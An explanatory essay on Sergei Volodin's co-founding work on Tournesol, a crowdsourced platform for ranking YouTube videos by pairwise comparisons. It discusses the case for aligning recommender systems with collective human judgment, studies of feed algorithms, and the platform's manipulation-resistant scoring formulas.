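# Sergei Volodin on aligning recommendation algorithms with collective human judgments

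## Volodin's part in Tournesol, and what the platform asks people to do

Tournesol is a free, open-source website where volunteers compare YouTube videos two at a time and say which one deserves to reach more people. Software turns those answers into a score for each video, and the site recommends videos by score. Sergei Volodin is a machine learning engineer with a master's degree from EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. He co-founded Tournesol with a group around Lê Nguyên Hoang, an EPFL scientist who also runs a science channel on YouTube.

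YouTube's own suggestions come from a recommender system, software that chooses which few items, out of very many, each user sees. Platforms commonly design these systems to maximise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks and watch time. In their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon describe such metrics as weakly correlated with what users care about. Aligning an AI system means making the goal it pursues match what people want from it. In *Tournesol*, the 2021 white paper that describes the platform, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues say the difficulty lies in finding an objective function (the quantity a system works to maximise) that is safe and desirable to optimise. The platform collects the human judgments they think such a function would need.

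### What Volodin built

Volodin's CV on the EPFL Alumni site lists them as Tournesol's co-founder and lead back-end and machine learning developer from June 2020 to May 2021. The dates fit Hoang's account in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* that a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time, then created the non-profit Tournesol Association in April 2021. The CV mostly lists engineering work, namely the server and database, the machine learning code, system administration and parts of the web interface, but two items relate more directly to how Tournesol scores videos.

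One is "online updates via Golden Ratio Search". An online update adjusts a score when a new judgment arrives, without refitting all the others. Volodin gives the method only that phrase, but it would presumably adjust one score while holding the rest fixed. Under the white paper's formula, the misfit between scores and judgments then has a single minimum. Golden-ratio search starts with an interval containing that minimum, measures the misfit at two points about 38% and 62% of the way along, and discards the part beyond the worse point. The golden-ratio spacing lets the next round reuse the remaining point, so it needs only one new measurement. Each round leaves about 62% of the interval, and ten rounds narrow it to under 1% of its original width. The method seems to have outlasted Volodin's time at Tournesol, since Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, still showed a golden-ratio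 tag on Tournesol's code in 2024.

The other item is Figure 8 of the white paper, which Volodin names as their share of the data analysis. It plots how the ranking of videos shifts as two constants in the scoring algorithm change. One constant sets how closely each contributor's scores follow the shared ones. The other holds the shared scores near zero, so that a single contributor can hardly move them. The ranking was sensitive to these settings. This did not surprise Hoang and colleagues, because contributors had covered the videos unevenly, and they expected the effect to fade once the platform had many very active contributors. That expectation seems mathematically sound. Until then, though, the order of videos on the site partly depended on two numbers the developers had picked, both set to 1, and Hoang and colleagues called for more work on what a "safe and ethical" choice would be.

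Volodin is the fourth of the white paper's sixteen authors, and the paper is Volodin's only listed publication on recommenders. Their other research includes a workshop paper on recovering the causal structure of a learning environment, which they began during an internship at Google, and an earlier optimisation paper with uses in power networks. There seems to be no recorded talk or solo essay in which Volodin makes the case for aligning recommenders, so that case has to come from the joint paper, the CV and forum posts. Arguments that appear only in the joint paper belong to all sixteen authors.

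### An earlier project on robustness

In the summer of 2020, as work on Tournesol began, Volodin was also an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. His internship project concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. When two programs have learned to compete against each other, researchers can freeze one and train a new opponent against it. The new opponent may learn an adversarial policy, which looks nothing like skilled play and wins by putting the frozen program in situations it cannot handle.

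Volodin worked with a simulated contest called YouShallNotPass, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Earlier researchers had found blockers that won without touching the runner. Volodin looked for a defence by training the two sides in turns and making the turns exponentially longer, so that each side had time to approach its best reply to the other. "We wanted to find defenses, and instead found more adversarial policies", Volodin writes in the EPFL Alumni CV. These included blockers that did splits and jumps.

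The contest was also cyclic. Policy A could beat B, and B could beat C, while C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single number for each policy's strength can then predict every winner, and a runner's defence against one blocker may fail against another. Volodin calls this a computational proof that the game is not transitive. The cycles were weak, however. In the closest matchup of a cycle, the winner took only about 54% of the games, so a ranking would still have been a fair approximation. Volodin does not connect the project to Tournesol's design, and it is best read as separate, earlier work on how trained systems fail under attack.

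### One comparison, as a contributor sees it

A contributor first chooses two videos. Tournesol's browser extension makes this easier by letting people compare videos they have just watched, save others to a "rate later" list, or import their YouTube history. The site then shows the pair side by side above a slider. In the 2021 version, the slider runs from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better), and 50 means the two are about equal.

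By default, contributors judge videos on one criterion, "should be largely recommended". Hoang and colleagues chose it because they thought it mattered most for any recommender, and because they feared that a long questionnaire would overwhelm newcomers. The criterion concerns what should spread widely, so a contributor can enjoy a video a great deal and still think that few other people need to see it.

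Contributors who want to say more can open nine optional criteria, each with its own slider:

| Optional criterion | What a high-scoring video should do |
|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | Improve nearly every viewer's picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | Present arguments with major consequences, and plans that would have a large impact |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | Catch a wide audience's attention and make people curious or ready to question their beliefs |
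| Encourages better habits | Motivate viewers to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Help viewers follow everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | Be accessible to a very large audience |
| Diversity and inclusion | Celebrate diversity and appeal to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | Be safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
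| Entertaining and relaxing | Entertain and relax |

("Engaging" here is a contributor's opinion of the video. It has nothing to do with engagement in the sense of clicks and watch time.)

For each criterion, the contributor can add a confidence rating from 0 to 3, where 0 has the same effect as skipping the criterion. The scoring algorithm uses this rating to weight the judgment. The site also records how long people take and how they move the slider, in the hope that researchers can later tell considered judgments from hasty ones. Contributors choose for each video whether their ratings are public or private. A comparison enters the downloadable database only if the contributor has made their ratings of both videos public, but private comparisons still affect the scores.

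The definitions in the table are demanding. To judge properly whether a video would improve "nearly all" viewers' understanding, a contributor would have to know a good deal about other people. Hoang and colleagues did not expect most contributors to read the definitions closely, and warned researchers that people would probably go by the name of each criterion. A high reliability score therefore reflects what contributors take "reliable" to mean, which may fall well short of the official definition. Most pairs of the nine criteria were only weakly correlated in the 2021 data, but "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" overlapped enough that Hoang and colleagues called them somewhat redundant.

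The extra criteria make search more flexible, because visitors can decide how much weight each one gets. Volodin gives the example of searching for the clearest and most trustworthy video on COVID vaccines, with a preference for diversity and inclusion.

### Why comparisons and not stars

Hoang and colleagues wanted a score on a continuous scale, since some videos are harmful to spread, some are mildly worth spreading and a few are very important. Asking for stars, or for answers on a Likert scale (options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), would have been simpler, but they doubted that people could supply such scores directly. Contributors might overuse the ends of the scale, or mean different things by the same number. In their example, a mathematics video whose reviewers are all extremely rigorous could get a lower reliability score than a video on another topic with easygoing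 reviewers.

When the same rigorous people judge which of two mathematics videos is more reliable, their strictness largely cancels out because it applies to both. But it cancels only within that pair. To place a mathematics video and a cooking video on one scale, contributors have to link them through a chain of comparisons, and in the 2021 data many videos were only weakly linked to the rest.

The slider also brings back some of the original problem. The white paper plots the answers of two contributors who had rated similar videos. One stayed close to the middle of the scale, while the other went much further towards the ends. The paper concludes that the gap between their scores would come from rating style, not real disagreement. The team hoped to correct for such habits, but the 2021 algorithm did not. The method also assumes that a person's comparisons can be reduced to one number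 per video. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer is clear, but no set of scores can reproduce all three.

Hoang was also among the researchers who reopened the question five years later. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) still see a strong case for comparisons, particularly near the top of the ranking. Good items tend to get the maximum rating, but a recommender most needs to tell the top 1% apart. Almost anyone can rate a climate-denial video as harmful and a talk by a UN climate panel expert as reliable. Deciding which of two decent climate explainers should reach more people is harder and more instructive. Most of the published research they cite also favours comparisons, with one exception.

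Comparisons are slower to give than ratings and harder to collect in bulk, because a contributor has to keep two whole videos in mind. They are also purely relative. Someone comparing two bad videos must still prefer one or call it a draw, and neither answer shows that both are bad, which a rating can do.

Fageot and colleagues therefore suggest asking for both ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose score it estimates from the data. A favourable rating puts the video above that neutral point and an unfavourable one puts it below, so both kinds of answer share a scale. With a fixed budget for questions, the mixture beat ratings alone and comparisons alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system focused its comparisons on those items. That is close to Tournesol's situation. However,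 the researchers tested their model on synthetic data with known true scores, and real volunteers may tire or contradict themselves in ways that the simulation leaves out. Comparisons were a sensible choice for the 2021 design because they help sort good videos from very good ones, but relying on them alone probably gave up useful information that volunteers could have provided with little effort.

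### How many people take part

Volodin reports in his EPFL Alumni CV that the project collected 50,000 pairwise comparisons from about 2,000 people, about 500 of them affiliated with research institutions. He doesn't date these figures, but he lists them under a job that ended in May 2021.

The average is about 25 comparisons per person, but the typical contributor made fewer. In the 2021 data, Hoang and colleagues found that a few people had provided most of the ratings and the majority had provided very few.

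The project is still running. ChromeBoard's *Tournesol Extension* page lists a new version of the Chrome extension from February 2026 and more than 4,000 users, and Tournesol's Firefox page lists another 1,707. Some of these users may never compare videos, because the extension shows Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page even without an account.

Researchers make up a large share of the people in Volodin's figures, about a quarter, partly because of how the site admitted contributors. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from around the launch, invited students, professors and researchers to sign in with an institutional email address so that their judgments would enter the database. The site placed less trust in addresses from general providers such as Gmail, as a precaution against fake accounts. Hoang and colleagues also expected young, male and technically minded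 people to be overrepresented, and were considering giving more voting power to contributors from underrepresented groups.

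## The argument for replacing engagement with considered human judgments

Hoang and colleagues never set out their case step by step. Most of it is in the white paper's introduction, mixed in with the description of the platform. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Recommenders shape much of what billions of people see.
2. Platforms now do work that journalists, teachers and public bodies used to do.
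3. Engagement is a poor stand-in for what people would endorse on reflection.
4. Developers should therefore fit a recommender's objective to reliable judgments gathered from many people.

The fourth is really the conclusion, but it needs support of its own, since someone could reject engagement and still prefer a different replacement.

### How much viewing starts with a recommendation

Hoang and colleagues write that in 2019, recommendations led to 70% of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day. Both numbers predate 2019. The 70% comes from a 2018 CNET article, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) traces it to the CES trade show that January. According to Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, the billion hours began as a daily watch time target that YouTube's leaders set in 2012 and aimed to reach by the end of 2016.

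YouTube's audience has kept growing. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, puts it at 2 billion viewers a day (conference transcript, Alphabet, *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube*, 2026). The average account watched 99.1 minutes a day in 2025, up from 87.2 in 2024, according to the analytics firm Digital i (reported in Media Confidential, *YouTube Surpasses Netflix in Average Daily Usage*, 2026).

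There seems to be no recent public figure for the share of watch time that comes from recommendations. The closest is from a 2026 marketing study by Metricool, cited in EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential*. In that study, 61% of unpaid views came from the feed for Shorts, YouTube's short videos, compared with 11% from subscribers and 9% from search. These percentages measure views, not watch time, so the 61% can't directly replace the old 70%, but it also suggests that most viewing starts with something YouTube chose to show.

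The premise about reach therefore seems sound, but it is weaker as a claim about influence, because a person who clicks on a recommended video from a favourite channel might have searched for it anyway.

### Platforms as editors

Hoang and colleagues use "intermediate bodies" for the groups that stand between individuals in a large society and judge which messages to pass on, amplify or hold back. Their examples include lawmakers, journalists, teachers and public health officials. They argue that platforms have taken over much of this role online, and give two cases. In January 2021 (misdated to 2020 in the white paper), Twitter, Facebook and YouTube banned a sitting US president long before any court had ruled on his part in the Capitol attack. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms often had to decide what counted as health misinformation months before the World Health Organization did.

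Both cases show that platforms hold editorial power, but they concern removing content or accounts, whereas a recommender edits by ranking items. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide a better example in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They found that X's algorithm gave posts by traditional media less prominence than a chronological feed did. A platform can't avoid this kind of editing, because there are far more videos than anyone can watch and it has to show them in some order.

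That doesn't mean volunteers should make the judgments. Hoang and colleagues say they want to empower intermediate bodies by building algorithms that can apply those bodies' judgment billions of times a minute. Whether a crowd of volunteers can stand in for such a body, like a newsroom or a health agency, depends on how good the volunteers' judgments are.

### Why watch time is a poor guide

A person's volition is what they would want to want after reflection, rather than what they want right now. Vendrov and Nixon describe it as what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. Engagement doesn't measure this, because it records only what people did.

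That might be good enough if the two usually went together, but under Goodhart's law, a measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure hard. Suppose a video's watch time is the sum of its value to the viewer and its grip, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If a recommender picks a video that beats the average by ten points, about five of those points will be value. Now suppose creators get better at producing grip, until its curve is twice as wide as the curve for value. The same ten points will then contain only about two points of value. This is a mild case because gripping videos are no less valuable than others in it, whereas with misinformation, the grip may come at the expense of the truth.

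A parent who hasn't decided whether to vaccinate a child and a nurse who knows the evidence well might both see two videos about a vaccine. One video is accurate but dull, and the other is gripping but misleading.

| What decides the ranking | First choice for the parent | First choice for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | Misleading video | Misleading video |
| Immediate preference | Misleading video | Accurate video |
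| Volition | Accurate video | Misleading video |
| Collective judgment of what to recommend widely | Accurate video | Accurate video |

The parent gives up on the dull video after two minutes and watches the misleading one to the end. The nurse also watches the misleading video to the end, but out of exasperation, and would say so if YouTube asked. On reflection, the parent would want to base their decision on good information. The nurse might decide that the misleading video is worth watching despite the irritation, because patients will bring it up.

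Collective judgment ranks the accurate video first for both the parent and the nurse, which suits the parent's volition but goes against the nurse's. Contributors judge what should spread, and their answer can be right for the public but wrong for a particular viewer. The ranking also depends on contributors recognising which video is accurate. Even if they do, the parent may switch it off after two minutes, so the best recommendation is probably a third video that is both accurate and lively.

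Real users show some of the same gap. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, they liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical amount of variation between tweets). But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the algorithm's were also much angrier.

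So engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted, except on politics, where it was a bad one. The study covers two weeks on one platform, and a quick answer about a tweet still falls short of a volition.

YouTube may also no longer use the target that critics have in mind. In the Alphabet transcript, Mohan says its recommendations look at long-term satisfaction and "not just watch time in the near term". Outsiders can't easily check how much weight satisfaction gets. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) found in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* that watch time still strongly affects Shorts recommendations. Their simulated viewers either skipped every video after three seconds or stayed for up to a minute when the title fitted a topic. Over 50 recommendations, staying nearly doubled the total relevance for a broad topic about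 Russia, from 8.10 to 15.92, but barely changed the result for the South China Sea dispute. These viewers weren't logged in and gave YouTube little information besides watch time. The researchers also measured only whether videos were on topic, not whether they were good.

### The evidence of harm, and the problem of measuring alignment

Critics of recommenders usually claim that these systems cause harm, not just that people's clicks differ from what they want. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon wrote that recommenders harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four sources they had linked. Two were news articles, and one studied what people believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah thought email could just as easily be to blame. Shah was not convinced either way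 about whether recommenders cause a major problem, and argued that without a clear problem to fix, it is hard to know whether a change will do good or harm.

In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument didn't depend much on this evidence, which is fair, since they mostly wanted to show that work on recommenders would help researchers align more advanced AI.

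Tournesol's case is more open to challenge. Strictly, it requires only that engagement differ from what people would endorse, but its urgency depends on the harm that algorithms cause. Hoang and colleagues list nineteen concerns about influential algorithms, from cyberbullying to existential risk, with one or two citations each, and don't try to weigh them.

Under the same post, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether the system was becoming more aligned. People would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in a basic sense it is already aligned. Asking people what they want doesn't settle the question, because they ask for uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows. The engineer didn't know what it would mean if Netflix served what people asked for and more of them cancelled.

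With Tournesol, the engineer could measure how closely a feed's order agrees with contributors' judgments, but this would measure alignment only if those judgments were good. Another commenter also disputed the starting point, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Hoang and colleagues cite a 2020 audit of YouTube as one of their sources on radicalisation. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, who helped write it, later worked on a study that suggests the opposite. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own taste. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were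 almost entirely centrist, and the other 93 came from a rare group that watched a lot of far-right content.

For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. The first account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

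On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. The baseline gap in the researchers' regression was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for random sidebar picks, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations adjusted within about 30 videos, while the homepage still showed a few far-right suggestions after 90.

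This is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't push ordinary viewers to the extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. The researchers note that they had no data from phones and that their accounts watched at an accelerated pace. Another weakness is that the real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations on, so earlier recommendations may have partly shaped the "taste" that the first account copied. And because the score measures a channel's political leaning, a misleading vaccine video on a politically neutral channel would count as moderate.

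Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is a reason to take the worry about earlier recommendations seriously. In 2023 they randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Users who were switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

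Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off and found no political effect. The results from X suggest that those findings don't rule out an effect from switching it on. Still, hostility between the parties didn't change in either direction, and results from X in 2023 may not apply well to YouTube.

Other researchers have tried changing a feed's objective. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for 9,848 stretches of viewing by 97 people. When told only to match the person's interests, the models narrowed the range of political views, and two of them moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. Adding an instruction to broaden the range and demote such videos reduced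 the problem in all three models. The lists lost some relevance but still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order. But nobody watched the reordered lists, and human reviewers agreed with the researchers' classifier on only 62% of the videos it flagged as problematic.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real users. It divided 9,386 participants into five groups and a control group. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension reordered the five groups' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, using a different ranking method for each group, while the control group kept the normal feeds. Across the five methods, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on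 Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, and neither their well-being nor their knowledge of the news improved.

One of the five methods is fairly close to Tournesol's idea. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Its effect on polarisation wasn't statistically significant, and it reduced time spent on X. That is a little discouraging for Tournesol, but it isn't a direct test, because the method relied on a model's predictions instead of comparisons made by real people. The wider result is more useful to Tournesol's case, since it shows that a platform can move away from pure engagement without users spending much less time on it.

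### Whose judgment should count?

Hoang and colleagues base their argument for collecting judgments mostly on the data recommenders learn from. Systems that learn from data take on its faults, and anyone, including people who want to manipulate a recommender, can feed it clicks and posts. They conclude that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", and that the first step is a secure set of human judgments. This supports careful data collection, but it doesn't yet show that the judgments should be collective, since a platform could instead ask each user what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for instance, researchers used survey answers to weight different values when reordering a person's Twitter feed.

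Milli and colleagues found a drawback to relying on individual wishes. When they reordered each user's tweets by what that user had asked for, the result was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking people from both sides what everyone should see may avoid this problem.

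Relying on considered judgments could also cause problems, and Shah describes two in his comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post. People asked for considered judgments might remove everything that seems like unworthy fun, until users get bored and leave. Or the people giving judgments might differ from the system's users, so that it steers everyone away from "mindless fun" that many of them wanted. Tournesol could have both problems, because it asks contributors what deserves to spread, and they are not a cross-section of YouTube's audience.

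A large crowd isn't necessarily reliable either. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers the simplest case, where people vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Hoang and colleagues recognize this danger for subjects like vaccination, where misconceptions can be widespread, and are looking into giving experts more votes. That would probably help with the two vaccine videos, but the result would reflect the public's judgment less, and someone would have to decide who counts as an expert.

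Tournesol's sliders partly address the question of taste by letting visitors weight the criteria for themselves. The site then ranks videos by the weighted sum of their scores. Suppose the accurate vaccine video scores 2 for reliability and −1 for entertainment, and the misleading one scores −2 and 2. With equal weights, the accurate video ranks higher, 1 to 0. For a user who gives entertainment three times the weight of reliability, the misleading one ranks higher, 4 to −1.

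The sliders give users back some control, but they can also bring back the video that the collective judgment had pushed down. Hoang and colleagues suspect that simple addition is the wrong way to combine criteria, because going from misleading to fairly reliable matters much more than going from fairly reliable to extremely reliable. A minimum reliability score would fit that idea but would take away some of the user's freedom. Users may also ignore the sliders. Vendrov and Nixon observe that almost nobody uses the detailed settings that recommenders already offer, and the Netflix engineer has had the same experience.

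Goodhart's law applies to Tournesol's scores too. If YouTube ranked videos by them, creators would have a reason to make whatever impresses contributors, such as a calm voice and a screen full of references, whether or not the content was sound. This could happen even if every contributor answered honestly. Contributors can compare only a tiny fraction of YouTube's videos, so Hoang and colleagues would like software to predict scores for the rest, perhaps from their captions. Those predictions would approximate the contributors' judgments, which themselves only approximate what is good to recommend. Shah points out that a model trained on too few judgments may give a high score to something terrible because its training data included nothing similar.

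Hoang and colleagues admit that they don't know how best to use the scores in a recommender that is both personalised and robust to Goodhart's law. They call this "arguably the most challenging" of the problems Tournesol raises. Until someone solves it, a platform would probably do better to treat the scores as one signal among several than to maximise them outright.

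## How Tournesol combines judgments and resists manipulation

Hoang and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data. By that standard, Tournesol has to control its own data too. Anyone who wants a video to spread has a reason to tamper with the scores. The crudest method is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker creates many accounts to gain extra influence. An attacker can also use a real account to give deliberately false judgments. Even a sincere contributor who slightly prefers one video may drag the slider to the end so that their opinion counts for more.

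### Checking that accounts belong to real people

Tournesol aims to have only one account per human, but Hoang and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prove this at scale. In 2021 the site relied mainly on email addresses, verifying contributors whose address came from a domain where mass-producing fake accounts seemed unlikely, such as epfl.ch or who.int. The team maintained the list of these domains by hand. Gmail and personal domains didn't qualify. The owner of a personal domain, or a hacker who took it over, could create any number of addresses.

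Only verified contributors influenced a video's global score, which Tournesol derives from all of them together. Everyone else still got individual scores, which estimate what each video is worth to one contributor. Hoang and colleagues concede that the email rule shut out most potential contributors and still couldn't guarantee that there were no fakes. The rule probably also made the verified contributors less representative, since a university researcher is more likely to have a suitable address than a self-employed plumber.

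Vouching was meant to let more people get verified. A contributor vouches for another account by confirming that it belongs to a real person with no second account, and a newcomer with enough vouches becomes verified. In 2021 the team was still looking for a version that a few dishonest contributors couldn't abuse.

### From slider positions to scores

The 2021 algorithm handles each criterion separately. It first converts the slider position into a number r = (position − 50)/50, which runs from −1 (the left video is far better) to 1 (the right video is far better).

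Let t be the left video's individual score minus the right video's. The algorithm looks for scores that keep ln(1 + e^(tr)) small. This is the loss, a penalty for scores that disagree with the judgment. If r is 1, the loss is about 0.13 when the right video is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. (The white paper's text at one point treats r = 1 as a preference for the first video, but the formula only makes sense if it favours the right-hand one, as the slider does.)

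The loss comes from the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which describes contests with a winner and a loser, so it is poorly suited to a slider. When r is 0, the loss is ln 2 whatever the scores are, so judging two videos to be equal has no effect on their scores, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Mild preferences have a similar problem. The loss for "slightly better" keeps shrinking as the gap between the videos' scores grows, so the algorithm treats this judgment as a weak push towards "far better".

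The next part of the formula adds a penalty of w × |θ − ρ| for the difference between each individual score θ and the video's global score ρ. The weight w is R/(3 + R), where R is the number of comparisons the contributor has made with that video. One comparison gives a weight of 0.25, three give 0.5 and nine give 0.75. Since the weight never reaches 1, someone who compares a video many times still has less than four times the weight of someone who compared it once. This limits the influence of the few people who supply most of the site's judgments.

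Finally, a penalty on ρ² pulls every global score towards zero, so a video needs support from several people to score highly. The algorithm chooses the individual and global scores that minimise the total:

sum of ln(1 + e^(tr)) + λ × sum of w|θ − ρ| + λν × sum of ρ²

The constants λ and ν set the strength of the last two parts.

### What a minority of attackers can do

Suppose five honest contributors each give a video an individual score of 1, and some attackers give it −100. Suppose also that these scores are fixed, everyone has a weight of 0.75, and ν is 1. λ then makes no difference, because it multiplies both of the remaining parts. Each person pulls the global score towards their own with a force of 0.75, however far away it is, and the quadratic penalty pulls it towards zero with a force of 2ρ.

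With two attackers, the honest side pulls the score up with a force of 3.75 and the attackers pull it down with 1.5, leaving a net upward force of 2.25. The pull towards zero at a score of 1 is 2, so the score stays at 1. With four attackers, the net upward force falls to 0.75, which balances the pull towards zero at a score of 0.375.

| Attackers, against five honest contributors | Plain mean | Plain median | 2021 global score |
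|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −27.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −43.9 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 6 | −54.1 | −100 | −0.375 |

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call the principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". In a mean, a vote pulls harder the further it is from the result, so a single voter can move the result anywhere. When each person's force is fixed, a more distant vote pulls no harder. This makes the system Byzantine resilient, meaning that a minority behaving arbitrarily can do only limited damage. That damage can still be noticeable, since four attackers out of nine cut the score by more than half.

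Six attackers against five honest contributors turn the score negative, and no formula could reliably prevent that. The algorithm has only six judgments one way and five the other, so a formula that favored the five here would also favor five attackers over six honest people. The quadratic penalty keeps the damage small in this example, but it protects less as the number of contributors grows. With 500 honest contributors and 600 attackers, the score would fall to −37.5.

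In the EPFL Alumni CV, Volodin calls the algorithms "byzantine-proof [resilient against <51% attacks]". That is fair if "resilient" means that a minority can't move a score without limit. However, the relevant majority is among the people who compared a particular video, not among all of Tournesol's 2,000 or so contributors. If only five people had compared a video, an attacker could take it over with six verified accounts.

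The same arithmetic helps explain the sensitivity in Figure 8, Volodin's plot of how rankings shift with the two constants. Suppose five people score one video at 1 and two people score another at 3, again with weights of 0.75. When ν is 1, the first video ranks higher, with a global score of 1 against 0.75. When ν is 0.25, the second ranks higher, with 3 against 1. A high ν limits the influence of small groups, but it also lowers the scores of good videos that few people have found. Hoang and colleagues planned to lower ν as more people joined. With very many contributors, the global score would be the median of the individual scores.

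### Whether exaggeration pays

Strategyproofness means that no participant gains by misreporting their judgments. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Strategyproof Learning* that this is a separate goal from Byzantine resilience. Researchers working on Byzantine resilience usually assume that the vast majority of users are honest, and often use that assumption to justify deleting outliers. In a political dispute, however, most people on every side might slightly distort their answers, and deleting outliers could silence minorities.

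Full strategyproofness is rare. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite two proofs from the 1970s that the only strategyproof voting rule that involves no chance and respects unanimous votes is a dictatorship. But the median is strategyproof when votes are numbers on a line and everyone wants the result close to their own number. Tournesol draws on this result by giving each person a fixed force. In the example above, attackers would have done just as much harm by scoring the video at −2 as at −100.

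But contributors move a slider rather than entering scores directly, and they can gain influence by exaggerating its position. Suppose two videos have equal global scores and someone compares them once. Under the 2021 formula with λ = 1, a slider at 60 pulls on each global score with a force of 0.1, while a slider at 100 pulls with a force of 0.25, the most that one comparison allows.

Hoang and colleagues admit that the strategyproofness theorem behind their framework "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, mainly because the theorem requires each answer to concern one quantity, whereas a comparison always concerns two videos. Someone can therefore push down a rival video while praising a favourite. The Bradley-Terry loss also fails a technical condition. They claim only that the unit-force principle suggests "a reasonable amount" of strategyproofness, and they call for more research. Volodin's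 51% figure concerns malicious minorities, so it doesn't conflict with this admission, but it also doesn't cover exaggeration by everyone else.

### Whether some votes should count for more

Equal voting power is only fair if the right people are voting. Hoang and colleagues were considering giving underrepresented groups extra voting power, which would depend on what contributors reported about themselves. In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) see a security problem with a related idea, predicting how people who don't take part would have voted. Malicious contributors would have a reason to claim they belonged to whichever group got the extra votes.

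Extra weight for experts has a stronger mathematical basis. The white paper cites a 1982 result by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush for independent voters facing a yes-or-no question. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time should therefore get over five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. If Tournesol could measure accuracy like this, giving everyone equal votes on vaccine videos would waste much of what the more accurate voters know. It can't, so it would have to rely on degrees and stated expertise, which are much less precise measures and which people can fake.

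### What Solidago changed

Since September 2023, Tournesol has run on Solidago, a six-stage scoring system. Volodin did not co-write the Solidago paper, so the changes below are other people's work, though three of its nine authors had also worked on the white paper.

The first stage gives each account a trust score. An account with a trusted email address starts at 1, and its owner can pass on some trust by vouching for others. If the owner vouches for one person, that person receives about 0.13. If the owner vouches for a thousand fake accounts, they share a little under 0.8. The fakes can vouch for more fakes, but Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues prove that the total trust created by one person's vouches is at most four times that person's own.

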